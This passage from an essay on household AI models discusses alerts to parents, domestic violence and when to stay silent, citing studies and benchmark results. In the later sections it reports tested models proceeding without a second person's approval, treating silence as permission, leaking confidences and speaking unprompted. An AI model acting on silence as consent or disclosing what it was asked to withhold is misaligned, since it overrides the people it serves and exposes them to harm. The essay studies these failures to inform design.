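4. If there is an immediate danger, the therapist tells the parents directly.

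The teenager is told first but can't veto disclosure once the criteria are met. This resembles contract referral, except that the parents set the criteria, so it matters a lot whether they list only self-harm or forty different things.

The families were mostly middle or upper-middle class, and parent and child worked on much of the plan together, so a teenager might have hesitated to ask for more privacy. The study is better evidence that such families can agree on a compromise than that teenagers would trust it when they needed it.

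### The alerts that companies send now

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. *OpenAI introduces parental controls on ChatGPT*, a report MEXC News reposted from another outlet, says that the software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message or phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. The company was also working out how to reach the emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

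In 2026 OpenAI added a second kind of alert, which tells parents when it has deactivated their child's account for violent threats or acts of violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. Parents first get a message that mentions an important update, and they can click through to learn which policy their child violated.

Parents receive these alerts only if their account is linked to their child's. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* explains that either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation, which the other has to accept. A teenager therefore knows in general that alerts are possible. He can unlink the accounts, but his parents are notified if he does. Adults who use Trusted Contact get a message when a particular alert is about to go out. None of these sources mentions such a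 message for teenagers, so it isn't clear that they get the same warning, even though they have to go on living with the person who receives the alert.

The alerts may also fail to arrive. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter default settings. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that the experts wanted the company to prove first that it could be trusted. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, after tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert came. Some other protections worked, including refusing explicit sexual roleplay.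 The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that OpenAI had named as a partner when it launched the controls.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total for one part of the testing. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Two in 450 isn't a detection rate, because one worrying conversation can contain many prompts and should produce only one alert. The silence on the linked accounts is harder to dismiss, and it means a parent who has heard nothing can't conclude that nothing is wrong.

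The tests covered missed alerts, but not how often parents receive false ones or what happens in the house after a true one. An assistant that relies on alerting a parent also gives the teenager no help if the alert fails, whereas one that had already spoken to him would at least have offered some.

### Three orders for a teenager

The assistant could respond to the cannabis in the bedroom by telling Ana and Ben first, telling their son first and setting a deadline, or telling all three together.

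| | Parents first | Son first, with a deadline | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| His chance to respond | After his parents have reacted | Before they hear | In front of them |
| His parents' wait | None | Up to a week | None |
| If it's a mistake | His parents may accuse him | He may clear it up alone | He can answer at once |
| Main risk | He smokes elsewhere and stops asking for help | He comes to harm during the week | A row that nobody has prepared for |

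An invented example shows how giving teenagers a week to explain can make reports to parents more accurate. Suppose the assistant detects what seems to be cannabis in 100 teenagers' rooms and is right about 60 of them. If it tells the parents first, 40 teenagers are wrongly suspected. If it tells the teenagers first, suppose 30 of those 40 can give an innocent explanation that the assistant can check, such as smoke that reached a neighbour's side of the house earlier. Six of the 60 who did smoke also happen to have an explanation that checks out. After a week, the assistant tells the parents of the other 64, and 54 of those reports are correct. The share of correct reports has risen from 60 to 84 percent, but six cases are missed and the parents hear a week later.

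For a boy who smokes at weekends, waiting a week does little harm, and he may use the time to tell Ana and Ben himself. If the assistant noticed that he was buying pills from a stranger online, a week would be too long, because a single pill could kill him. It should then tell him and both parents at once. It should do the same if it sees signs that he is thinking of suicide, but as it contacts his parents, it should also tell him that it is doing so and why. If he is unconscious, it should tell his parents first, for the same reason that it told Ana first when Ben was on the kitchen floor.

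A deadline also makes sense only if his parents should eventually be told, and they shouldn't be told about some findings. If the assistant notices that he has bought condoms, or infers from his music and messages that he is gay, it has no reason to tell anybody. A doctor could keep what a competent 15-year-old says about contraception confidential indefinitely, and a household assistant has even less justification for disclosing it.

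The assistant can't assess Gillick competence, for the same reasons it can't judge whether Ben's mother understands a choice, so the family has to decide in advance which kinds of finding the parents will hear about, and how soon. The son should see the list and argue about it before it applies to him. For his sister, telling the parents first makes sense now, and telling everyone together may suit her at ten or eleven. OpenAI's alerts stop abruptly when the company decides a user has become an adult. Ana and Ben could instead shorten their son's list each birthday, so that by 18 he has the same control as his father.

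## When would telling the person first tip off an abuser?

Suppose the kitchen speaker picks up Ben shouting, a slap, and Ana crying out. This finding is about both Ben and Ana. If the software files it only under Ben, because it matched his voice, the person-first rule goes badly wrong. The assistant waits until Ben is alone, tells him that it heard him hit his wife, and asks who else should know. He says nobody, so the assistant tells no one else.

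If a household speaker hears Ben abusing Ana during an argument and tells him first, he learns what it can hear. He can then unplug it or take the next argument out to the garage. He may also decide that Ana set the speaker up to catch him, and punish her for it.

The arguments for the rule don't support telling Ben. Ana has at least as strong a claim as he does to decide who knows about the slap. Only Ben can stop hitting her, but he already knows he does it, so telling him gives him nothing he needs to stop. Ana would also have no reason to trust a speaker that kept such a secret from everyone but him.

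Other findings about conduct that endangers someone else don't raise this problem. When Ben drives drunk he endangers his daughter, but being told about it gives him no obvious reason to hurt her. If he is told about a finding that he has been violent, he may punish someone else for it.

### The person at risk hears first

The natural fix is for the AI to tell Ana first, privately, and let her decide what happens next. This changes only who counts as the person concerned. It must apply only to findings that suggest one household member is deliberately hurting, threatening or controlling another. Otherwise, the AI would also have to tell Ana first about the wine, since Ben's drinking puts her at risk too.

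Ana knows that Ben slapped her, so telling her about it achieves little. But she may not have a number to call, or know what the speaker recorded and who can play it back. The assistant should therefore offer help instead of reporting a finding: "Are you all right? I can put you in touch with someone who helps when home isn't safe. I haven't told anyone." She may not know about controlling behaviour, though, such as Ben listening to her voice recordings every evening.

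People who help survivors of partner violence also leave the decision to the survivor. *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (Havron, Freed and colleagues, 2019) describes a service in New York in which technologists checked the phones and accounts of 44 survivors. A case manager who advised them said that clients are "the only ones who know what risks are being posed". Ana may know things the assistant doesn't, such as that Ben keeps a knife in the car, or that she is leaving on Friday and needs him to suspect nothing until then. A well-meant call to her sister on Wednesday could ruin the plan.

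One objection is that a frightened person's choice isn't free. If Ana turns down help while Ben is in the next room, her answer is weak evidence of what she wants. But overriding her doesn't make her any freer, and she would have to live with the result. The assistant can treat her "no" as her answer for tonight and make the offer easy to take up later.

### What American and British health rules say

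The American health privacy rule follows the same order as the repair. Section 164.512(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations covers adults whom a health provider reasonably believes to be victims of abuse, neglect or domestic violence. The provider may report this to an authority that the law authorises to receive such reports, in any of these circumstances:

- The law requires the report.
- The victim agrees.
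- A statute or regulation expressly authorises the report, and the provider judges it necessary to prevent serious harm to the victim or other potential victims.
- A statute or regulation expressly authorises the report, and the victim is too incapacitated to agree. An official must also state that waiting would materially damage enforcement and that nobody intends to use the information against the victim.

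Paragraph (c)(2) gives the victim the right to be told about the report unless telling her would put her at risk of serious harm. It makes a second exception for a personal representative, someone with legal authority to act for her in health matters. The provider need not tell the representative if that person seems to be responsible for the abuse and telling them would be against her interests. The paragraph does not require anyone to inform a suspected abuser.

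The exception for serious harm shows a limit of the repair. If Ben reads Ana's messages, he will also see what the assistant sends her, so it should wait until it can reach her safely. The exception for representatives matters for Ben's mother. If her dementia is advanced, the assistant would probably tell Ben about her missed lunches and tablets. But if it hears him hit her, it must not tell him, even if she once named him as her contact. The rule leaves both exceptions to the provider's professional judgment, which a home assistant doesn't have, so its maker would need to write simpler conditions.

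In Britain, the GMC excuses doctors from asking for a patient's consent to a disclosure when asking would endanger someone or defeat the purpose of the disclosure. Both exceptions can apply when the patient is the violent one. A doctor who has good grounds to tell the police that a patient is beating his mother doesn't have to ask him first, and needn't tell him at all if that would be unsafe.

A victim's refusal usually stands, like any other patient's, but the GMC makes an exception when other people remain at risk, for example from someone prepared to use weapons, or when domestic violence may endanger children. Ana can therefore refuse help for herself, but her refusal doesn't settle what should happen if Ben is also hitting their daughter. British doctors can also take a case to a multi-agency risk assessment conference, a local meeting about how to help people at high risk of murder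 or serious harm, while an assistant with the same suspicion has nobody to consult.

### When the abuser has the password

Freed, Palmer and colleagues, in *A Stalker's Paradise*, spoke to 39 survivors of partner violence and 50 professionals in New York, and found that many abusers needed no technical skill. They describe a "UI-bound adversary", a person who is logged in as a legitimate user and does harm through the ordinary menus. Most security design assumes instead that the attacker is a stranger. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's device, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts. On a shared phone plan, the abuser could often see from the bill whom the victim had called.

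Suppose Ana, who holds the account in this house, hits Ben. The app already shows her the voice log. If the assistant speaks privately to Ben at night and the conversation appears in the log, Ana can read it the next morning.

If Ben is violent, Ana's ownership of the account protects her only a little. Freed and colleagues heard from 28 participants about victims who had shared their passwords while the relationship was good. When victims later resisted, abusers often used threats. Nine survivors said their abuser had found and deleted evidence they had collected. One had kept a journal of altercations on her phone until her partner told her the phone needed an update, forced her to give up the password and erased the journal.

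A nominated contact, like a shared password, can become unsafe later. Ana might have named Ben in January as the person to tell if anything serious happened to her, and a later finding might implicate him. The assistant should skip any contact whom the finding implicates, and it must not tell them they have been removed.

An abuser can also ask the assistant directly: "I'm worried about Ana. Has she seemed upset? Who has she been talking to?" A kind husband might use the same words. Technology built for care is often used for abuse too, and Freed and colleagues heard 47 accounts of abusers tracking people through location services, including apps for finding friends or lost phones. An assistant can't tell a kind husband from an abusive one by his tone, so it should tell both that it doesn't discuss what it notices about other adults. Ben could also claim that Ana hits him, so that the assistant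 treats him as the person at risk.

If the assistant locks Ben out of the log as soon as it suspects him, he may become more violent to regain control. Havron and colleagues warn against automatic fixes for this reason. They found possible spyware, compromised accounts or exploitable settings for 23 of their 44 clients, but advised clients to talk to a professional about safety before changing anything. Some clients left with their devices unchanged. A paralegal told the researchers that in some cases it would be better to leave the spyware on. Even a printed handout could be dangerous to take home. An assistant can tell Ana what Ben can see and let her decide whether and when to change it.

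Neither study measured how often discovery leads to violence. Both recruited people who were already getting help in one city, and in each study only one survivor reported still living with the abuser. In *Stories from survivors*, Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues (2017) divide survivors' experiences into phases of physical control, escape and life apart. A home assistant would mostly meet people in the phase of physical control, where these two samples provide the least evidence and a mistake is most dangerous because the abuser is nearby.

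### Screens, logs and silence

An assistant that never speaks to Ben about the slap can still let him know that it noticed.

| Leak | What Ben might notice | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared screen | A message for Ana on the kitchen display | Never show private messages on shared devices |
| History | An entry at 9:40, or a gap where there should be one | Keep every adult's private conversations out of the log |
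| Phone bill | A call to a helpline | Warn Ana before connecting the call |
| Read receipt | A mark showing that Ana has opened something | Send no receipts for private messages |
| A message about something else | That the speaker listens after midnight | Hold back new messages that reveal what it can hear |
| Silence | No comment on a crash that it would usually mention | Respond to every crash in the same way |

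Deleting the 9:40 entry is a poor solution if the log records everything else, because Ben could learn as much from a gap on the night of an argument as from a transcript. Ana is safe only if the log leaves out all private conversations, even those about tablets and birthday presents, so that Ben can't infer anything from a missing one.

Even a message about something else, such as Ben's drinking, could tip off an abuser. The assistant was supposed to mention the slurred commands and the bottles after midnight so that Ben could explain them. If he were violent, he would learn from these details exactly when the speaker can hear him. So once the assistant has signs of violence, it should not raise the drinking with him if it hasn't already.

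Silence is harder to deal with, because it can also reveal suspicion. Suppose the assistant usually asks whether everyone is all right when it hears something break, but says nothing when it suspects violence. Over 100 noisy nights, it suspects violence on 20 and stays silent on all of them. On the other 80, it speaks up 72 times and stays silent 8 times. It therefore suspects violence on 20 of the 28 silent nights, or 71 percent, and Ben could roughly work this out without arithmetic. If the assistant spoke up on only 8 of the 80 ordinary nights, silence would mean suspicion just 22 percent of the time, barely more than the 20 percent Ben would have guessed anyway. It would be better for the assistant to ask the same question aloud after every crash, whatever it suspects. Ana may not be able to answer honestly in front of Ben, but he can't tell from the question whether the assistant suspects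 violence.

The same applies if Ben asks, "Did you say anything to Ana last night?" The assistant should give everyone the same reply to such questions from the day the household installs it. If it starts refusing only after the slap, Ben can infer that it spoke to Ana.

### Who is hurting whom?

*Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020) suggests that voice recognition could help a device identify who might be suffering abuse and notify "the appropriate party". Working out who that is may be the hardest part, because a microphone may pick up two people shouting, a thud and someone crying, but give no way to tell who pushed whom.

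Victims sometimes shout or hit back. Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar (2025), in *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, questioned 86 victims in Norway, most of them recruited through shelters. Ninety percent said they had at some time been psychologically aggressive to a partner, and 37 percent said they had committed at least one physical assault. But for the last year of the relationship, they reported an average of 51 physical assaults by the partner and about 3 of their own. An assistant that judged from a single bad evening could easily mistake the victim for the abuser, though it might recognise the pattern if it listened for a year.

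Telling the wrong person can be worse than saying nothing. In an invented example, telling the victim does 4 units of good, while telling the abuser does 20 units of harm. If the assistant identifies the victim correctly 75 times out of 100, it does 300 units of good and 500 of harm. It would have to be right more than 83 percent of the time to do more good than harm, even if it already knew there was violence.

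A maker can avoid much of this with a standing offer. The assistant could tell each adult privately, at installation and every month afterwards, that anyone who feels unsafe at home can ask it for help, and explain who can see the request. The offer doesn't depend on anything the microphone has picked up, so it can't go to the wrong person or reveal a suspicion by its timing. But it relies on Ana to ask. If she is too frightened, or has never thought of what Ben does as abuse, a monthly reminder may not help her, whereas a private question after the slap might have.

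### When a child is at risk

The repair gives the decision to the person at risk, but a six-year-old can't make it. If the assistant hears Ben hit his daughter, it should tell Ana, not Ben, and do so out of his hearing. If Ana may be the one hitting her, it should tell Ben. If it can't tell which parent is responsible, or suspects both, neither is safe to tell, and it needs someone outside the house to tell.

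American privacy law also treats children separately. Section 164.512(c)'s duty to inform the victim doesn't cover reports of child abuse. Health.mil's *Victims of Abuse, Neglect, or Domestic Violence*, a guide to the rule for the military health system, explains that a provider may report suspected child abuse to the authorities without the child's or parent's consent. Requiring a parent's consent would give a violent father the same veto that the person-first rule gives Ben.

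Reporting can still hurt the abused parent. In most American states, the laws on reporting child abuse count a child's exposure to domestic violence as a harm to the child. If the assistant reported that the daughter had seen Ben hit Ana, child protection officers might investigate Ana for failing to protect her daughter. One survivor told researchers that the authorities took her children and "charged me with allowing domestic violence to happen to me". For a child who has witnessed violence but isn't in immediate danger, helping Ana to safety may protect the child better than a report about both parents.

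If her 15-year-old brother is the one at risk, the assistant should tell him first, but it can't then tell his parents after a week, as it usually would with a teenager. If his father is hitting him, he needs to be able to choose another adult to be told instead, perhaps an aunt or a teacher. An automatic report to the authorities could stop him from asking for help. Shaw, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *It Would've Been So Beautiful…*, interviewed 21 people in one American state who had survived sexual assault as adolescents. Sixteen said that mandatory reporting, which required certain people to notify the authorities, had deterred them from seeking formal help. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* describes a similar effect in India, where every adult must report child sexual abuse and adolescents keep quiet about their need for sexual health services or counselling. The boy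 can't have complete control over who finds out if he is in serious danger, but before he confides in the assistant, it should tell him what it will have to pass on.

### Should the assistant call the police automatically?

Makers might prefer to avoid these judgements by having the assistant call the police whenever it hears violence. Mandatory reporting laws are the closest real-world test of that policy. According to *Service Providers' Attitudes Toward Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, the case for these laws is that they are meant to protect victims and spare them from having to report their own partners, and that they create a third-party record that may help in court. Ana may want the violence to stop but not dare to call the police herself.

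*The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study of how these laws affect people who need help. It analysed answers from 2,462 adult survivors who completed a survey while waiting to chat with an American domestic violence hotline. Thirty-five percent had at some point not asked someone for help because they feared that person would have to report it, more than four times the share who had been through an actual report (about 8 percent).

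They most often avoided friends and relatives, followed closely by medical and mental health staff. Of the 718 who answered the written questions, 19 percent had turned to nobody. They feared that a partner would come out of jail and kill them, that the family would lose its only income, or that they would lose their children. Many American states require only certain professionals to report, so some of these people may have been wrong to think a friend had to. People who wrongly believe that a smart speaker calls the police will avoid it too.

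Honest warnings don't solve the problem. Of the 341 people whom a helper had warned about a duty to report, 61 percent changed what they told the helper. Many left out the violence or stopped seeking help, and only 2.5 percent said the warning led them to tell everything and trigger a report. People can't choose what a smart speaker hears near it as they choose what to tell a helper, but they can move out of its range. Mandatory Reporting Is Not Neutral's *Mandatory Reporting and Intimate Partner Violence* quotes another survivor from the same survey, whose partner became more abusive after a report and "just makes sure no one is listening to us".

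Studies of people who have been through a report disagree sharply on whether it helped.

| Study | People with a report | Where researchers found them | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lippy and colleagues, United States | About 200 | Hotline chat | 17% | 63% |
| Earlier study in Kentucky, summarised by Vølstad and colleagues | 24 | Not given | 75% | One person |
| Vølstad and colleagues, Norway | 39 | Shelters, police and a treatment service | 64% | 13% disagreed that they were better off |

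People who contact a hotline still need help, so the American sample would rarely include those whose problems a report had solved. The Norwegian sample was skewed the other way, since nearly all the participants had left the violent relationship and were in touch with services. Lippy and colleagues acknowledge that they came to the subject concerned about the harm state intervention does. Vølstad and colleagues, by contrast, cite a review which found that some researchers had emphasised the minority of victims who opposed mandatory reporting over the majority who supported it. The World Health Organization doesn't recommend mandatory reporting laws, but the same review found no empirical support for that position.

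Consent may explain part of the difference. Of the 39 Norwegians, 33 had agreed to at least one of the reports about them, and the other six had agreed to none. Norwegian law also leaves more room, because anyone who believes that severe or persistent violence is likely must either report it or try to avert it by other means, such as helping the victim reach a shelter. These results support an assistant that offers to call the police for Ana, but they are little evidence for or against one that calls against her wishes.

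Doing nothing is also risky. In a Norwegian study of 224 killings by partners between 1990 and 2020, 70 percent of the victims had been in contact with services beforehand. When victims had seen professionals, those professionals passed information about the risk to other professionals in only 21 percent of cases. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a report would have prevented, but a rule that the assistant must never act without the victim's agreement would be too strict. If it hears an attack that could kill Ana, the ordinary tests for danger apply, and it should call for help without asking anyone. For other situations, Ana could choose a phrase in advance that makes the assistant call the police, so that she can ask for them in front of Ben.

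### The cost of a wrong suspicion

Most thuds and screams in a home have harmless causes, such as a film, a dropped pan or two children fighting over a tablet. Suppose 20 of 1,000 households have a violent member, and over a month the assistant flags 16 of them, along with 49 of the 980 others. Only 16 of the 65 flags, about 25 percent, are correct. If the assistant called the police after every flag, officers would visit 49 households with no violent member.

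A private question to Ana does much less damage. She was there, so she knows the scream came from the television and can dismiss the question. But she can't check a report that Ben hit their daughter while she was at work. If the report is wrong, it may end a marriage or start a custody dispute, and a six-year-old's account may not settle what happened. So the assistant needs much better evidence before it tells someone about violence they didn't witness, unless the child may be in immediate danger.

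With the drinking, Ben heard first and could point out a mistake. But the assistant can't ask him to explain suspected abuse without warning him, so he may never learn that it suspected him or get the chance to correct it. That is a reason to do as little as possible with the suspicion beyond asking Ana. The assistant shouldn't label Ben an abuser in its records, share the label with other services or let it affect how it responds to him months later.

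If Ana wants evidence, the assistant could help her keep the original recording and the time it was made, without adding its own conclusion that Ben hit her. Havron and colleagues report that several of their clients planned to use in court what the consultations had found. The recording could help Ana there too, and if the assistant had mistaken a film for real violence, Ben could play the same recording to show the mistake.

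## Could an assistant deliver the message privately and keep the confidence?

Suppose the assistant is sure enough about Ben's drinking to mention it, knows that the voice was his, and has no sign that anyone is in danger. It still has to tell him without anyone overhearing, and then keep the matter private even though his wife can ask it whatever she likes.

### A private channel and a good moment

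The kitchen speaker is a poor choice because Ana may be reading silently in the next room, where its microphone can't detect her. A written message on Ben's phone avoids this, since he decides when to open it. The notification should read "You have a private message" and not mention the wine, in case the phone is lying face up on the table. Even those words would make Ana curious if they appeared only when something was wrong. If every adult already gets the monthly offer of help for anyone who feels unsafe, one more notification reveals little.

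Phone notifications usually pass through a company's servers, and the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed saw much more risk once data left the home network. A maker could send only an empty notification through those servers and have Ben's phone fetch the text from the speaker over the home wifi. Ben's mother may not use a phone at all, so she might prefer to hear her messages from a speaker in her bedroom.

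*Understanding User Perceptions of Proactive Smart Speakers* (2021) describes a three-week field study in which 13 people used a Google Home modified to start conversations. The researchers' software predicted with 71.6 percent accuracy whether someone would respond, and people's boredom and mood were related to how available they felt. But Ben may be drunk even when he is bored and available, so late Saturday morning is a better guess for this message than any evening, even if he is talkative at eleven at night.

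Other people's presence matters too. *May I Interrupt?* reports an online survey about smart speakers that start conversations. Participants rated eight scenarios surprisingly positively, but some worried about privacy, losing control and the speaker interrupting social activities.

### Ask, don't assume

The most useful evidence on how to raise something comes from a Samsung-funded experiment in a rented studio flat. Six people each spent about two and a half hours there with what they believed was a prototype voice assistant. In each session, a design student in a control room watched through four cameras and typed the assistant's lines. The students could also operate the lights, blinds and television, but they asked permission every time. One man was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to turn the music down. He said the suggestion was exactly what he wanted,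 but he still didn't want the assistant to act without asking.

Participants often refused or ignored suggestions they liked. A woman who told the assistant to leave the television on said afterwards she would be glad if it asked again another day. The students started about 30 exchanges per session, and none of the six participants reported being annoyed. Those who received advice about their wellbeing, such as a reminder to wash up after eating, took it well and said they wouldn't mind hearing it daily if the wording varied and the assistant didn't rush them. One participant said she could talk about a hard day more openly with the assistant than with her family, who might worry or nag.

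Ben's case is harder than any of these. The participants were aged 22 to 30, most lived alone, and they knew cameras were recording them. The subjects were music, television and dirty dishes, which few people are ashamed of. One participant said he would want the assistant to make fewer suggestions, or only answer requests, when other people were around. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) recreated the experiment with AI characters in place of the participants and found broadly similar patterns in how the assistant started conversations. That may help designers try out ideas cheaply, but the AI characters have no real marriage that a disclosure could damage.

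The experiment supports asking Ben what he wants and not reading too much into a refusal. It gives no reason to expect that he will welcome the subject.

### What to say to Ben

The message should describe what the assistant observed and leave the interpretation to him. It might read:

> "This is private, and it isn't urgent. Over the past six weeks the household has ordered about six bottles of wine a week, up from two. On eleven nights I heard bottles after midnight, and on most of those nights I had trouble understanding what you asked me. There may be a simple explanation. I haven't told anyone what I noticed. I would tell someone without your agreement only if a person were at serious risk, and I'd let you know first if it was safe to. Ana can see the wine orders in the shopping history, as she always could. You can ignore this, tell me what I've got wrong, ask me where to get advice,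 or ask me to help you tell someone. Shall I bring it up again, or leave it?"

The assistant tells Ben "I had trouble understanding you," which is a fact about the assistant that Ben can explain with a dental injection or a noisy dishwasher. It doesn't call his speech slurred or call him a heavy drinker, because both are conclusions. It mentions the shopping history because a promise of confidence has to be accurate. If Ben believed that nobody could see the orders, he would think the assistant had betrayed him when Ana next looked at the grocery bill.

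Avoiding a diagnosis also limits what the assistant can later repeat. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled American adults who had used AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Participants mostly told the assistant what they needed for a task, and saved the name of a condition for medical questions or times when they expected it to help. The assistants' memory features spared them repeating themselves, but also carried facts about their disabilities into conversations where those facts didn't belong. If a household assistant stores "Ben has an alcohol problem", that label could come up in any later conversation. A count of bottles over six weeks is less damaging and soon goes out of date.

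The four choices in the message need different follow-ups.

| Ben's reply | What the assistant does | What it stores, for Ben only |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses it | Drops the subject without asking why | The date it raised the matter |
| Corrects it | Checks the explanation if it can | The correction, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake |
| Wants help | Offers a number, an appointment or some reading | Only what he asks it to remember |
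| Wants to tell someone | Helps him find the words, or passes on wording he has approved | What he approved, and for whom |
| Doesn't answer | Tells nobody | The date, as with a dismissal |

Some current models get the last row wrong, even though it looks obvious. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how voice models behave in conversations between several people. In some cases, one person asks for something that only another person can approve, and the other never gives an opinion. The models with openly published weights went ahead anyway in 28.6 percent of these cases, and in 33.3 percent when given a written transcript instead of audio. An assistant that made the same mistake with Ben would take his silence as permission to tell Ana.

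Ben should decide whether the assistant raises his drinking again, and he may not decide on the spot. If he says "not now", the assistant can try once more in a month, with new figures and different wording. If he says "never", it should stop, even if the orders keep rising, unless the drinking begins to endanger someone else. If he doesn't answer, one more message seems reasonable. A third would be nagging, and he might start ignoring all its private messages, including more urgent ones.

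### "Has Ben been drinking?"

Suppose that a week later Ana is alone in the kitchen and asks the assistant, "Has Ben been drinking?" The assistant has three ways to protect Ben's confidence.

The assistant could lie and say "Not that I've noticed," which would probably end the conversation, and Ben would be grateful. But Ana may be asking because she has to decide who drives the children on Friday, and she would be relying on a false answer. Once she found out, she would have reason to doubt everything else the assistant told her. "I don't know" would also be a lie if the assistant has six weeks of observations. Ben has a right to ask the assistant not to pass on what it noticed, but not to have it deceive his wife.

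If the assistant refused only when there was something to hide, its refusal would give Ben away, just as silence after a crash could reveal that the assistant suspected violence. Suppose 100 people ask about their spouses, and the assistant has a finding about 20 of the spouses.

| If it has noticed nothing, the assistant | Refusals with no finding | Refusals with a finding | Chance that a refusal means a finding |
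|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Answers "no" half the time | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Always refuses | 80 | 20 | 20% |

The last row is the only one in which Ana learns nothing, because she could have guessed 20 percent before asking. So the third option is a policy of never answering such questions about any adult. The assistant could reply, "I don't discuss what I notice about any adult here, whether or not there's anything to discuss. If you're worried about someone, I can help you find advice."

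The policy has to cover every adult, even when the news about them is good. If the assistant confirmed that Ben's mother hadn't been drinking, Ana could ask about her first, then about Ben, and compare the answers. The policy also has to cover indirect questions, such as "Have you sent Ben any private messages?" or "Say 'blue' if he's fine." The assistant shouldn't reply noticeably more slowly or sound more sympathetic when there is a finding. The policy covers only facts about the people in the house, so Ana can still ask about the house itself, such as whether the front door is locked or how many bottles of wine the house ordered, which is in the shopping history.

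If Ana asks, "Would you tell me if Ben were drinking?", the assistant can truthfully reply that it wouldn't, unless someone were at serious risk. This answer describes a policy that is the same in every home.

If the assistant's policy is announced when the household installs it, Ana won't hear her first refusal on the night she asks about Ben, when she would naturally take it as an answer. She can also object or choose another product before there is a secret to keep. A good set-up would have each adult ask the assistant a question about another and hear it refuse. Ana would then remember getting the same reply in January, when Ben was sober and she had no reason to ask. A paragraph in the terms of service wouldn't have that effect. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which many users didn't know that their voice recordings were stored permanently.

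### Why Ben shouldn't be able to opt out of the silence

It seems natural to let each adult decide whether the assistant may answer questions about them. Ben controls the information, so he should presumably be free to release it.

People with nothing to hide would be the most willing to let the assistant answer questions about them. Suppose that 60 of the 80 spouses without a finding and 2 of the 20 with one switch on "answer questions about me". The assistant then refuses to discuss the other 38, and it has a finding about 18 of them. A refusal therefore means a 47 percent chance of a finding, up from 20 percent, even though the assistant has followed everybody's instructions. Ana could also ask Ben why he hasn't switched the setting on.

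The assistant should therefore offer no such switch. Ben can still tell Ana himself or have the assistant deliver a particular message, because neither changes how it answers her questions. A couple who want to hear everything together can choose that at installation, as long as both agree and the choice covers both. They should then review it on a fixed date each year rather than be able to cancel it at any time, because a partner who cancelled in the week the wine orders doubled would effectively be admitting they had something to hide.

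Silence also has a downside in homes where nothing is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 adults, the detector did not flag 825 people, and only 15 of them drank harmfully. A "no" from the assistant would have been right about 98 percent of the time, and a worried wife would have slept better. Spouses who ask probably have more reason to worry than average, so the real figure would be lower, but many would still miss out on true reassurance so that the assistant can speak privately to the people who do have a problem. Someone who values the reassurance more could reasonably prefer an assistant that never looks for signs of drinking and so has nothing to report.

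### How well current models keep a secret

*MSI-Bench*, published in September 2026, is the closest test of whether a voice model could follow such a policy. Its 1,152 cases, half in English and half in Mandarin, are short scripted conversations between two or three people in settings such as homes, shops and offices, with synthetic voices and background noise. In the paper's example, a parent quietly asks the assistant to order a birthday present and keep it secret from their daughter, who then asks what is in the package that's arriving.

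Delivering a message privately and keeping the confidence is a "selective disclosure" case. In the test, someone tells the assistant what to withhold and from whom, and at the end that person asks about it. To pass, the model has to withhold the facts and still do anything legitimate it was asked to do, such as ordering a present. Another AI model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, graded the answers, and human raters agreed with about 83 percent of its judgments.

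A separate test measures whether the assistant stays silent when nobody has addressed it. The researchers cut a conversation off while people are still talking to each other, and any reply from the assistant counts as a failure.

| Model | Secrets kept, English | Secrets kept, Mandarin | Spoke before anyone addressed it, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4% | 53.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT Realtime 2.1, highest reasoning setting | 82.3% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
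| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% | 35.4% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, open weights | 57.3% | 19.8% | 92.2% |

Each selective-disclosure score comes from 96 cases. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 82 and failed 14, only three cases better than GPT Realtime 2.1. The gap between English and Mandarin is much larger and should worry households that speak another language.

A model can also fail by not doing the legitimate task, so not every failure is a leak. But the assistant has to keep the confidence every time Ana asks, and she may ask more than once. If every failure were a leak and each question were an independent test, an assistant that succeeded 85.4 percent of the time would get through five questions without a leak only 45 percent of the time.

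Better audio processing wouldn't solve the problem for the strongest models. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the audio with a transcript that labelled each speaker, the Gemini models still failed 10 to 22 percent of the cases about secrets and permissions. Since the transcript showed who had said what, these failures were errors in deciding what to do. Gemma 4-12B, a smaller open model, improved by more than 40 points with the transcript, so its main problem was following the audio.

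The results on restraint suggest a different danger. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the second-best overall score in English but spoke out of turn in nearly half the probes. If Ana tells Ben's mother that the wine is running out quickly, an assistant like that may join in.

Ben's situation is harder than the benchmark. In *MSI-Bench*, somebody gives an explicit instruction to keep a secret, but Ben may never have told the assistant to keep anything from Ana. A model can also apparently pass the benchmark by withholding the facts, so a reply like "I promised not to say" might count as a success, even though in Ana's kitchen it would reveal that there was something to hide.

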